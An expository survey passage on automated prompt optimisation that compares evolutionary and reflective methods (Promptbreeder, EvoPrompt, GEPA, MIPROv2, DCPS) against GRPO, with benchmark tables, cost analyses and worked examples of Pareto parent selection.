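All figures in this table are for PaLM 2-L. Plan-and-Solve is a handwritten method in which the model makes a plan before it answers.

| Task | Plan-and-Solve (improved version) | APE | OPRO | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.5% | 77.9% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Algebra, multiple choice | 39.4% | 45.7% | | 62.2% |
| Common-sense questions | 73.3% | 67.3% | | 85.4% |
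| Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 50.1% | 38.4% | | 71.8% |

On Ethos, the hate-speech task, Promptbreeder evolved two long prompts that scored 89%, compared with 80% for the prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". Its best GSM8K prompt was the single word "SOLUTION". As with OPRO on the same model, gains this large may not carry over to models trained to follow instructions, which seem to depend less on a few opening words.

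Fernando and colleagues counted how often each kind of change on GSM8K produced a child that scored higher than its parent. Writing a fresh mutation prompt from the problem description succeeded 42% of the time, rewriting an existing one 23%, and direct mutation with an unchanged mutation prompt 12%. These rates are partly due to chance, because each score is based on a random 100 questions, so even an exact copy would sometimes beat its parent. Ablations give better evidence of what each part contributes. Removing parts of the self-modifying machinery one at a time lowered performance in nearly every case on the mathematics tasks and Ethos, most of all when the search no longer rewrote the problem description at the start.

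When the units also contained worked examples, the examples affected the score far more than the task prompts did, and many task prompts evolved into nonsense. On one arithmetic task, the two evolved prompts were "The mutant" and "mutant". Selection removes only text that lowers the score, so meaningless text can survive when the wording barely affects the score.

### What a population buys and what it costs

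A search that keeps only its best prompt gets stuck when no small change improves that prompt. Keeping a population lets the search follow several lines at once, and a prompt that scores lower now may supply a useful part later. Guo and colleagues varied the population from 4 to 12 prompts. Accuracy on two classification tasks tended to rise with population size, especially with differential evolution, while on text simplification six prompts did about as well as ten.

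The cost grows with the population. With $N$ prompts, $T$ generations and $|D|$ validation cases, EvoPrompt makes

$$N\,T\,(1+|D|)$$

model calls. For the classification tasks this is $10\times10\times201=20{,}100$, of which only 100 write prompts. Promptbreeder typically ran 1,000 to 2,000 fitness tests of 100 questions each, or 100,000 to 200,000 rollouts, each with two model calls.

Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, estimated that one EvoPrompt run costs about $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Claude Opus 4. Their method reduces the cost by "racing", which resembles successive rejects but drops a prompt as soon as enough others are significantly better. CAPO also picks parents at random, which avoids the tests needed to rank them.

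### How selection on the average shrinks diversity

A population helps only while its members differ. Suppose the library has 30 validation messages and room for two of these three prompts:

| Prompt | Loans (of 20) | Events (of 5) | Buildings (of 5) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18 | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| Q, a child of P | 18 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| R | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 |

Selecting by average score keeps P and Q and discards R, even though Q does no better than its parent on any kind of message and R is the only prompt that deals well with buildings. Crossover can then no longer combine R's instructions with P's. The children of P and Q will probably resemble them, and within a few generations the whole population may be variations on one prompt.

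In premature convergence, most prompts in the population become alike and most mutations stop helping. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes this as the main difficulty in tuning a genetic search over prompts. The remedies it tests include choosing parents at random, adding new prompts from outside, and restarting part of the population. These remedies did not solve the problem on a task of grading reviews with GPT-2.

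EvoPrompt can use either a genetic algorithm or differential evolution. In the genetic algorithm, all 20 prompts compete for ten places, so closely related high-scoring prompts can fill them. In differential evolution, each prompt competes only with its own trial version. Guo and colleagues found that differential evolution produced longer prompts of more varied length and introduced more new words in later generations. But its trial prompts all draw on the current best prompt, so they also grow more alike.

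The language model can also reduce variety. *Evolutionary thoughts* (2025) reports that mutations written by a model tended to make the population less diverse, so its search uses them less often. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports that models also tend towards particular structures when they rewrite computer programs. To maintain variety, Promptbreeder leaves near-duplicates out of the lists it shows the model. When a search gets stuck, it can also put random characters in front of the prompt to be rewritten or lower the fitness of prompts that resemble many others.

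Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *C-Evolve* how diversity among prompts can help. They evolved three separate populations, called islands, with Qwen3-8B as the task model on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. For comparison, they rebuilt AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system for computer code, to select prompts by their individual scores. The best prompts from its three islands scored 41.15%, 36.73% and 37.07%. When a model chose the most representative of their three answers to each question, the combined score was 41.15%, the same as that of the best prompt alone.

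C-Evolve instead defines a prompt's fitness as the average score of the groups of three it belongs to. Its three prompts scored 40.47%, 39.79% and 38.77% individually, no better than AlphaEvolve's best, but reached 43.88% together. The 2.7-point gain over AlphaEvolve's best is small enough for chance to explain some of it. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) notes that GEPA also avoids relying on a single average, by keeping a set of candidates with complementary strengths. However, *SPLICE* (2026) points out that children of one parent can fill that set.

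### EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder as later baselines

Researchers now use both methods mainly as baselines. Zehle and colleagues ran EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm on GSM8K with Llama 3.3 70B. It raised accuracy from 43.8% to 53.8%, while CAPO reached 79.2%. CAPO's prompt included two worked examples, which probably account for part of the difference, but CAPO also beat its competitors across all their tests when it used no examples. EvoPrompt's winning prompt was little more than a paraphrase of the initial prompt.

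Results for Promptbreeder are harder to interpret because later studies often use only part of it. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025) started it with five mutation prompts and five thinking styles to match the costs of the other methods. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) includes a "PromptBreeder" request to combine the best aspects of two parents, whereas crossover in the original copied a whole task prompt.

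Evolving prompts does not guarantee an improvement either. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 49% of 72 runs with six optimisers on Claude Haiku scored below the unoptimised prompt.

*Select Smarter, Not More* (2026) describes how EvoPrompt fails on mathematics tasks, where both forms ended with prompts such as "Let's solve the problem." On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, OPRO scored 78.0% with a prompt that told the model to identify every quantity and relationship and translate them into one exact expression. *Select Smarter, Not More* attributes the difference to the optimiser model's input. OPRO shows it task examples and earlier prompts with their scores, while EvoPrompt shows it only the prompts to be combined.

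EvoPrompt uses scores to choose which prompts the optimiser model sees, but it does not show the model the scores. Showing them may not be enough. In Fernando and colleagues' early trials, the model could not interpret the fitness values and copied prompts from the list instead. Even a model that understood the scores would learn only that, in the library example, P got 23 messages right and R got 20. To improve P on purpose, it would also need to know that most of P's mistakes were on messages about buildings.

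## GEPA: reflection on traces and selection by task

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is an evolutionary search that uses the details of individual cases, which EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder lose by averaging scores. Its optimiser model reads a record of what happened on individual cases before it rewrites a prompt, and the search chooses parent prompts by their scores on individual cases. Agrawal and colleagues released it in July 2025 and presented it as an oral paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

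According to GEPA's *Showcase*, the project's own list of users, Google has built the method into two products for developing AI agents, and Microsoft AI, Databricks, Dropbox and the bank Nubank have also used it.

### The search loop

GEPA can optimise a system with one module or several. It first divides the labelled cases into a feedback set and a Pareto set. The optimiser model learns from the feedback set, while the Pareto set only supplies scores. In their experiments, Agrawal and colleagues used the training cases as the feedback set and the validation cases as the Pareto set.

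The search scores the seed prompts on every Pareto case and puts them in a pool as the first candidate. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool as the parent.
2. Pick one of its modules. The modules take turns.
3. Run the parent on a minibatch of three cases from the feedback set and record what every module does.
4. Score the three outputs and collect text feedback on them.
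5. Show the optimiser model the module's current prompt, the records, the scores and the feedback, and ask for a new prompt for that module.
6. Run the system with the new prompt on the same three cases. If the average score has not risen, discard the new prompt.
7. If it has risen, add the new candidate to the pool and score it on every Pareto case.

When GEPA has used all its rollouts, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the Pareto set. DSPy still uses minibatches of three and revises the modules in turn by default, although a user can have it revise all of them at once.

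The test in step 6 takes three rollouts, while a full pass over the Pareto set took 300 on several of the benchmarks. The test is also lenient. If an edit makes no difference and the system answers any given question correctly half the time, the second run on three questions still has a 34% chance of beating the first. An edit can also pass by adding a rule that fits only these three cases, because the optimiser model has just read them.

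Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that a candidate can pass the test and still score below its parent on the full validation set. GEPA keeps such a candidate in the pool, where it may become a parent if it does best on some cases. GEPA also shuffles cases without regard to the parent's weaknesses, so Chen and colleagues tried other ways of choosing the three in each minibatch. Filling the whole minibatch with frequent failures and neglected types of case sped up early progress but did not reliably improve the final result. Replacing at most one of the three with a case aimed at a known weakness gave higher average validation scores across six benchmarks.

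### What the optimiser model reads

A trace is the record of a rollout. It contains each module's input, reasoning and output, along with any tool calls. ProTeGi shows its optimiser model the task model's wrong answers, whereas a trace also shows the steps that led to them. GEPA's credit assignment therefore depends on how well the optimiser model reads the trace.

The metric can supply more text. A program that grades computer code may compile it, run it and get an error message before it returns a score of 0, and the message is more useful than the 0. GEPA therefore extends the metric $\mu$ to a feedback function $\mu_f$, which returns both:

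$$\mu_f(\Phi(x),m)=(\text{score},\ \text{feedback text})$$

Someone has to write this function for each task. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that need information from several Wikipedia articles, Agrawal and colleagues' function listed the articles the system still had to find at each stage. For IFBench, it listed the instructions the output had followed and those it had broken. Written comments from human graders can also serve as feedback. If the function returns no text, DSPy inserts a sentence stating only the score, so the optimiser model has to work out the cause from the trace alone.

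Feedback can also bring in outside knowledge. In one early experiment, GPT-4o wrote small programs for a specialised AMD chip, and the feedback function used each error message to look up the relevant section of the technical manuals. The score was vector utilisation, a measure of how fully a program uses the chip. It averaged 4.25% with a simple prompt and 16.33% when the system could consult the manuals as it worked. With a prompt found by GEPA, it averaged 26.85% without access to the manuals, presumably because the prompt already contained their most useful parts.

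GEPA's short request tells the optimiser model to work out the task from the examples, write any specialised facts into the new prompt, and include any general strategy that worked. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, tested the instruction about facts on sorting bank customers' messages into 12 categories, whose names appeared only in the feedback. GEPA scored 0.664. Their own simpler optimiser, which always revised the best prompt so far, scored 0.372 without a similar instruction and 0.856 with it. On a task whose seed prompt already listed all the labels, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 0.061.

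### One turn for the library assistant

Suppose GEPA is improving the library assistant from the TextGrad example. It picks the query module, whose prompt is "Write a search query for this question." The minibatch produces these results:

| Question | Query | Score | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does Mill Road open on Saturdays? | library Saturday opening hours | 0 | The search missed the Mill Road page. |
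| How do I renew a loan? | renew a loan | 1 | Correct. |
| Is there parking at the Ashdown branch? | library parking | 0 | The search missed the Ashdown page. |

The optimiser model writes a new prompt: "Write a search query for the library's website. Each branch has its own page, so copy the name of any branch from the question." With this prompt the search finds both pages. The first answer is now correct, but the third is still wrong because the answer module misses a line about parking. The score rises from one in three to two in three, and the new candidate joins the pool. When GEPA later updates the answer module's prompt, a trace like the third one can show the optimiser model that the search found the right page but the answer was still wrong.

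### From one line to a page of rules

The seed prompt for HotpotQA's second search, quoted earlier, named only the two inputs and the output. After many rounds of revision, GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini has six numbered parts, and most of their content could only have come from runs of the system.

The prompt first explains how the system works and why rewording the question will not find the missing articles. It then describes a common failure, in which the first search finds an article on one thing the question mentions but the missing article is about something broader. For example, if the first search found a song and the question concerns the album, the query should look for the album. The prompt then gives a procedure in which the model checks the summary for people, places or works that could lead to the answer, and ends by specifying the output.

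One of the sample queries in GEPA's prompt is "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which probably comes from a single training question. MIPROv2's prompt for the same module contains a statement that the model is an expert, an instruction to think step by step, and worked examples, but none of the rules in GEPA's prompt.

In GEPA's best candidate for GPT-4.1 Mini on HotpotQA, one of the four modules, the one that writes the second summary, still had its one-line seed prompt. GEPA probably tried to revise that prompt too, since it works on the modules in turn.

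The first revision often brings most of the gain. In the PUPA test, a system must get help from a powerful outside model without revealing the user's private details. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the seed prompts scored 82.3. A revision that explained what counts as private and how to replace it raised the score to 91.0. Two more revisions, which made the prompt longer and more specific, raised it to 94.4 and then 94.7.

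### Choosing a parent case by case

The simplest way to choose a parent is to always take the candidate with the highest average score. Agrawal and colleagues show a run in which this method found one improvement, then spent the rest of the budget trying and failing to refine it. GEPA instead looks for candidates that score highest on at least one task.

For each Pareto case $i$, the selection rule finds the highest score that any candidate has reached and lists all the candidates that reached it. It then removes every dominated candidate. A candidate is dominated if another one scores at least as well on every case and better on at least one. The candidates that remain form the Pareto frontier, and GEPA draws the parent from them at random. If $f_k$ is the number of cases on which candidate $k$ has the highest score, its chance is

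$$P(k)=\frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}$$

Suppose the pool for the library assistant has four candidates and the Pareto set has four questions.

| Candidate | Opening hours | Parking | Renewals | Events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

B dominates A because it gets every question right that A does, plus the parking question. It dominates D for a similar reason. B does not dominate C, which is the only candidate to answer the events question. After A and D are removed, B has the highest score on three questions and C on one, so GEPA draws B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4.

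A beam of two, ranked by average, would keep B and either A or D. It would drop C, which has the lowest average but the only instructions that work for events. GEPA's frontier keeps C, and it would also keep the prompt that handled messages about buildings in the evolutionary example, although that prompt had the lowest average of the three. GEPA would not return C itself, because it returns the candidate with the best average. C helps only if its descendants keep what it does well and improve on the other tasks, or if GEPA merges it with another candidate.

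The rule becomes less selective with a larger Pareto set. With 300 cases, a candidate is dominated only if another matches or beats it on every case, which is rare. Cases that all candidates solve, or all fail, also count towards every candidate's $f_k$. Suppose two candidates both solve 140 cases and both fail on 100, while X alone solves 40 and Y alone solves 20. X has the better average, 60% against 53%, but $f$ is 280 for X and 260 for Y, so X has only a 52% chance of being selected. One lucky answer to a hard question can also keep a weak candidate on the frontier.

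### Merging two lines of descent

GEPA changes one module at a time, so one line of descent may have improved the query prompt while another improved the answer prompt. The optional merge step combines these improvements. It looks for two candidates on the frontier that share an ancestor and have improved on it by changing different modules. Neither candidate can be a descendant of the other.

The merged candidate takes each module's prompt from whichever of the two lineages changed it. If both did, it uses the version from the candidate with the higher average score. If neither did, the prompt stays the same.

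| Candidate | Query prompt | Answer prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | original | original | 0.50 |
| X | revised | original | 0.70 |
| Y | original | revised | 0.65 |
| X and Y merged | revised | revised | not yet known |

Unlike EvoPrompt's crossover, GEPA's merge moves whole prompts and needs no call to the optimiser model. The merged candidate must still improve its score on a minibatch before GEPA fully evaluates it, because two prompts that evolved separately may not work well together. The conditions are strict, so merges are rare, and Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five per run.

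### The two main comparators: GRPO and MIPROv2

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes a group of attempts at the same input, and the method compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If three of 12 attempts succeed, each success gets a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the successful outputs more likely and the failed ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. These values contain no information about why an attempt failed, so the method needs many attempts. Agrawal and colleagues used 12 attempts on each of four inputs per step for 500 steps, or 24,000 attempts per benchmark. They trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model,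 a common way to save computing resources. On one two-search task they also trained all the weights, and GEPA's lead was about the same.

MIPROv2 searches over instructions and worked examples together. For each module, it first prepares 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples, which it collects from runs in which the system succeeded. This gives 324 combinations for one module and about 11 billion for a system with four modules. MIPROv2 searches these combinations with Bayesian optimisation. It tests some of them, estimates from the scores which instructions and example sets tend to do well, and tests more combinations that include those. It does not rewrite an instruction after seeing it fail. Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA about the same number of rollouts as MIPROv2 on each benchmark.

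### Results on six benchmarks

The first version of the paper covered fewer tasks. The latest one has six, four of which use systems with several modules:

- **HotpotQA:** questions that need several Wikipedia articles.
- **IFBench:** requests with precise constraints on the output, with different constraints in the test set from those in training.
- **HoVer:** finding all the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim.
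- **PUPA:** getting outside help without revealing private details.
- **AIME-2025:** 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, each attempted five times.
- **LiveBench-Math:** a mixture of mathematics problems.

The first table gives the test scores with Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights.

| Benchmark | Unoptimised | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
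| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 64.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 86.3 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 52.4 |

On average, GEPA gained 9.62 points over the unoptimised systems, compared with 3.68 for GRPO and 2.61 for MIPROv2. GEPA's budget ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, while GRPO's was 24,000.

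GRPO won on AIME by 6 points, or nine answers out of 150. On LiveBench-Math, GEPA led GRPO by less than one test question. Both are mathematics tasks with a single prompt, where the optimiser model has few specialised facts to pass on. The soft-prompt experiment described earlier is consistent with this, since written instructions to check intermediate results reproduced almost none of the effect of reinforcement learning on a mathematics model. GEPA's large wins came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the feedback names the missing articles.

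Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 rollouts, while GRPO scored below the unoptimised system after 24,000. A more informative comparison is the number of rollouts GEPA needed to match GRPO's best validation score, which ranged from 243 to 1,179 depending on the benchmark. GRPO might also have improved with more training, as Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

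The second table gives results for GPT-4.1 Mini, which GRPO cannot train because the model's weights are not public. TextGrad received the same scores and feedback text as GEPA, except for feedback on individual modules, which it does not support.

| Benchmark | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA | GEPA with merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
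| HoVer | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 66.4 |

GEPA's average gain was 12.19 points, compared with 5.64 for MIPROv2 and 6.11 for TextGrad. HotpotQA contributed heavily to all three averages, but GEPA also led on average over the other five benchmarks, gaining 8.4 points compared with 2.8 for MIPROv2 and 2.5 for TextGrad. Yang and Shi cite an independent study in which GEPA did not improve the HotpotQA results of reasoning models run locally.

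GEPA's six runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total and MIPROv2's cost $76. GEPA's prompts cost less to use afterwards because they were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include whole worked examples.

Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 1.1 points, with gains on three benchmarks and a loss on HotpotQA. It lowered Qwen3 8B's average by 2.5 points, mostly because the IFBench score fell by 10 points, to well below that of the unoptimised system. The two mathematics benchmarks each use only one prompt, so there was nothing to merge. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the losses to using the same settings for both models, which may have caused merging to happen before Qwen's lines of descent had become different enough. DSPy nevertheless turns merging on by default.

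### How much the selection rule contributes

Agrawal and colleagues also tested two other ways of choosing the parent in GEPA, leaving the rest unchanged, with Qwen3 8B on the four benchmarks with several modules. One always took the candidate with the highest average score, and the other kept a beam of four, as ProTeGi does.

| Selection rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average | Gain |
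|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 | |
| Highest average | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 | +6.05 |
| Beam of four | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 | +5.11 |
| Pareto | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 | +12.44 |

The Pareto rule scored highest on all four benchmarks and roughly doubled the gain. MIPROv2 averaged 55.1 on the same four, so GEPA with greedy selection would only have matched it, despite using traces and text feedback. This suggests that GEPA also needed a search that avoided getting stuck to beat the older optimiser. The evidence is limited to one small model, and beam search beat greedy selection on IFBench but did worse on the other three benchmarks.

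### Where the rollouts go

Most of GEPA's rollouts go on validation. These scores help it choose among candidates, but the optimiser model learns nothing from them. If $b$ is the size of the minibatch, $V$ the size of the Pareto set and $a$ the share of new prompts that pass the minibatch test, one turn of the loop uses on average about

$$2b+aV$$

rollouts. The first term covers the minibatch, which both the parent and the new candidate must run on. Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop*, report a run on LiveBench-Math with 100 validation problems, in which 17% of turns led to a full validation. With a minibatch of three, this gives $6+17=23$ rollouts per turn, which agrees with the 219 turns they got from a budget of 5,000. About three-quarters of the budget therefore went on validation. With 300 validation cases and the same pass rate, the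 share would be nearly 90%.

Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts. Calls to the optimiser model were a small share of the work, at 17 to 92 per run. Yang and Shi measured tokens on seven tasks and also found that reflection used a small share, 2% to 15% of the total, while minibatch tests and full validations used the rest.

This changes how to divide the labelled data. DSPy generally recommends putting 80% of the cases into validation, but for GEPA it recommends the smallest validation set that still represents the task, leaving as many cases as possible for training. A smaller validation set lets the search try more prompts for the same money, but it makes the choice among them less reliable, because a lead on 30 cases is more likely to be luck than a lead on 300.

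*Explore More, Validate Less* reduces the number of full validations by leaving them until the end of the search. Until then, a new prompt only has to pass the minibatch test to join the pool and become a parent. Once the pool has 100 prompts, the method validates 20 of them and returns the best, whereas GEPA made 30 full validations in the same experiments. Between them, two versions that choose the 20 in different ways beat the alternatives in seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing at random did about as well as using a small neural network to predict the scores.

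Zhang and colleagues kept the full validations but made several proposals per turn. Their version draws $P$ parents from the frontier, gives each one $N$ different minibatches, and evaluates the resulting $P\times N$ candidates in parallel. With two parents and two minibatches per parent, a LiveBench-Math run took 4.1 hours instead of 7.7.

With the same number of rollouts, the batched search also scored higher on the test set. The best setting reached 72.1% on LiveBench-Math and 60.0% on HoVer, against 68.9% and 49.0% for the ordinary loop. These scores are probably somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several settings, picked by test score. One setting that Zhang and colleagues examined more closely, with two parents and four minibatches each, gained 3 points on LiveBench-Math and 6 on HoVer.

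On LiveBench-Math, the ordinary loop scored higher than the batched version on validation but lower on test. Its score fell by nine points from validation to test, while the batched version's fell by two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary loop's choices gradually adapt to the validation cases because it uses the same cases after every accepted proposal, and that a batched search adapts less because it makes several proposals between checks of the scores.

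## What reflection and evolution add to plain search

GEPA reflects on traces, keeps a Pareto frontier and sometimes merges two lines of descent. Like plain generate-and-select, it also writes dozens of prompts, scores them on labelled cases and returns the best one, so some of its gain would appear without any reflection. To find out how much, a researcher has to run both methods at the same cost and compare their test scores.

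Let $S$ be the test score, $\pi_0$ the seed prompt, $\pi_M$ the prompt that a method finds with a given budget, and $\pi_G$ the prompt that generate-and-select finds with the same budget. Then

$$S(\pi_M)-S(\pi_0)=\big[S(\pi_G)-S(\pi_0)\big]+\big[S(\pi_M)-S(\pi_G)\big]$$

A method's improvement over its seed prompt is the gain from writing many prompts and keeping the best, plus whatever reflection or evolution adds. A comparison with the seed prompt measures only the total, which can be large even when reflection or evolution adds nothing or makes the result worse. Seed prompts are often a single short sentence, so almost any serious attempt improves on them.

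*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. A handwritten prompt gained 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. GEPA needed only two revisions, which told the model to put only the answer in the final box and to prefer exact values to decimals, and specified how to write the letter of a multiple-choice answer. An optimiser model might have written the same rules after seeing a few solved examples, so comparing GEPA's prompt with the seed prompt and a handwritten one can't show that the 5.6-point gain needed reflection.

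### The DCPS audit

Chen's simple baseline, used earlier to introduce the optimisation loop, is called Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS). Chen put it into the experimental set-ups of more elaborate optimisers, in place of their special parts, to see how much of the score remained. Each round has four stages: sampling a few training examples, generating a prompt from them, evaluating it on a fixed subset of the validation cases, and selecting it if it is the best so far. The optimiser model receives no traces or criticism, and its weights never change. The examples do not go into the final prompt unless that model copies them. Chen counts the call that writes a prompt as one rollout, so a search of $I$ rounds with $n$ validation cases costs

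$$(n+1)\times I$$

rollouts. For HotpotQA this was $51\times20=1{,}020$, so the whole search consisted of 20 prompts.

### DCPS against GEPA

Chen ran DCPS, GEPA and MIPROv2 on GEPA's six benchmarks. In the table, GPT-4.1 Mini both wrote the prompts and followed them.

| Benchmark | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | GEPA | DCPS | GEPA rollouts | DCPS rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
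| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 50.20 | 56.85 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

GEPA gained 10.9 points over the unoptimised systems, and DCPS gained the same with 55% fewer rollouts. Including the final test, DCPS cost an average of $7.70 per benchmark and GEPA cost $11.34.

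The averages are equal, but the two methods scored very differently on individual tasks. GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math, while DCPS led by 5.0 on HoVer, 4.0 on PUPA and 1.7 on IFBench. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 62.5 and DCPS 62.1. Each method led on the same tasks as before, and GEPA also led on AIME, by 4 points. This repetition across two models is better evidence of a real pattern than any single gap in the table.

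The HoVer comparison is uneven because DCPS had a second attempt and GEPA did not. DCPS's first run used 620 rollouts and scored 45.7, below GEPA. Chen judged that budget too small and reported a run more than ten times as long. If the table used the first run, DCPS would average 59.6 with about 690 rollouts per benchmark, which is 1.5 points behind GEPA with less than a fifth of GEPA's rollouts.

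Chen also extended the search on two tasks where GEPA had beaten DCPS. On HotpotQA, using 6,120 rollouts raised DCPS's score from 59.0 to 63.7 with GPT-4.1 Mini, most of the way to GEPA's 65.0, but did not help with Qwen3 8B. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the rollouts raised the validation score but lowered the test score, probably because the search overfitted to the validation cases.

Chen suggests that traces help GEPA on HotpotQA by showing which retrieval or reasoning step failed. The audit removes traces, the Pareto frontier and merging all at once, so it can't confirm this. The GPT-4.1 Mini figures come from single runs, and the two methods had different budgets on every task except HoVer. Chen therefore presents the results as points on a cost curve rather than as a ranking.

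Chen's scores are not directly comparable with those Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, because the unoptimised baselines differ. On AIME, Qwen3 8B scored 47.3 without optimisation in Chen's runs and 27.3 in theirs, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 40.0 in Chen's and 49.3 in theirs. Comparing DCPS's 48.0 on AIME with their 49.3 would make DCPS look worse than no optimisation.

### Training the prompt writer

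Another way to improve on plain search is to train the optimiser model, as Kwon and colleagues did in 2024 with StablePrompt. The optimiser, a language model, receives a few random examples and proposes prompts. The frozen task model runs them, and the prompts' scores serve as rewards. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another form of reinforcement learning, then changes the optimiser's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely.

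Chen froze the model that writes the prompts and kept the rest of StablePrompt unchanged, which makes this a cleaner test than the one against GEPA. Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model, both wrote the prompts and responded to them. The table gives averages over three runs and the cost of one run.

| Tasks | Trained writer | Frozen writer | Difference | Cost, trained | Cost, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
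| Text classification (GLUE, SuperGLUE) | 76.7 | 77.1 | −0.4 | $5.96 | $1.93 |
| Classification (BIG-Bench) | 57.6 | 57.2 | +0.4 | $4.76 | $1.35 |
| Text generation (BIG-Bench) | 63.0 | 60.7 | +2.3 | $2.76 | $1.06 |
| Instruction induction | 48.7 | 44.3 | +4.4 | $9.98 | $1.10 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 55.9 | 54.1 | +1.8 | $9.57 | $2.63 |

Training made no detectable difference on classification and helped on the other three groups of tasks. On instruction induction, more sampling could replace training. A frozen writer given 100 passes through the training data instead of 30 reached 48.6 for $5.90, although Chen did not give the trained writer the extra passes. The frozen runs cost less mostly because they fitted on a graphics processor that cost $0.40 an hour instead of $1.50. Except on instruction induction, they took slightly longer than the trained runs.

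Training a model to write prompts may help more when the prompt controls an agent. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used GRPO to train only the model that writes prompts for a frozen ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. In the GEPA comparison, GRPO trained the model that answers the questions.

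The trained writer raised the share of needed articles among the agent's top five results on HoVer by 7.3 points and the F1 score of the answers on HotpotQA by 11.0 points, but it brought little benefit on GSM8K. It gained more from a larger rollout budget than reflective search did. Part of its advantage may be that it produced different search strategies for different types of question, whereas a task prompt found by GEPA has to work for all of them.

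### Equal and very small budgets

In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) limited each optimiser to 250 calls to the task model and tested them on seven benchmarks with five models. The starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", averaged 59.0%. GEPA raised this to 59.9%, MIPROv2 to 61.0% and OPRO to 61.5%. OPRO beat GEPA even though it doesn't reflect on errors as GEPA does.

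GEPA returned the seed prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs, because on most of the benchmarks its first pass over the validation set needed 300 rollouts, more than the whole budget. With GPT-OSS-20B as the task model, GEPA scored about 60% up to 300 calls and 64.3% at 350. A user with a small budget could shrink the validation set, so the result counts against GEPA's settings more than against reflection.

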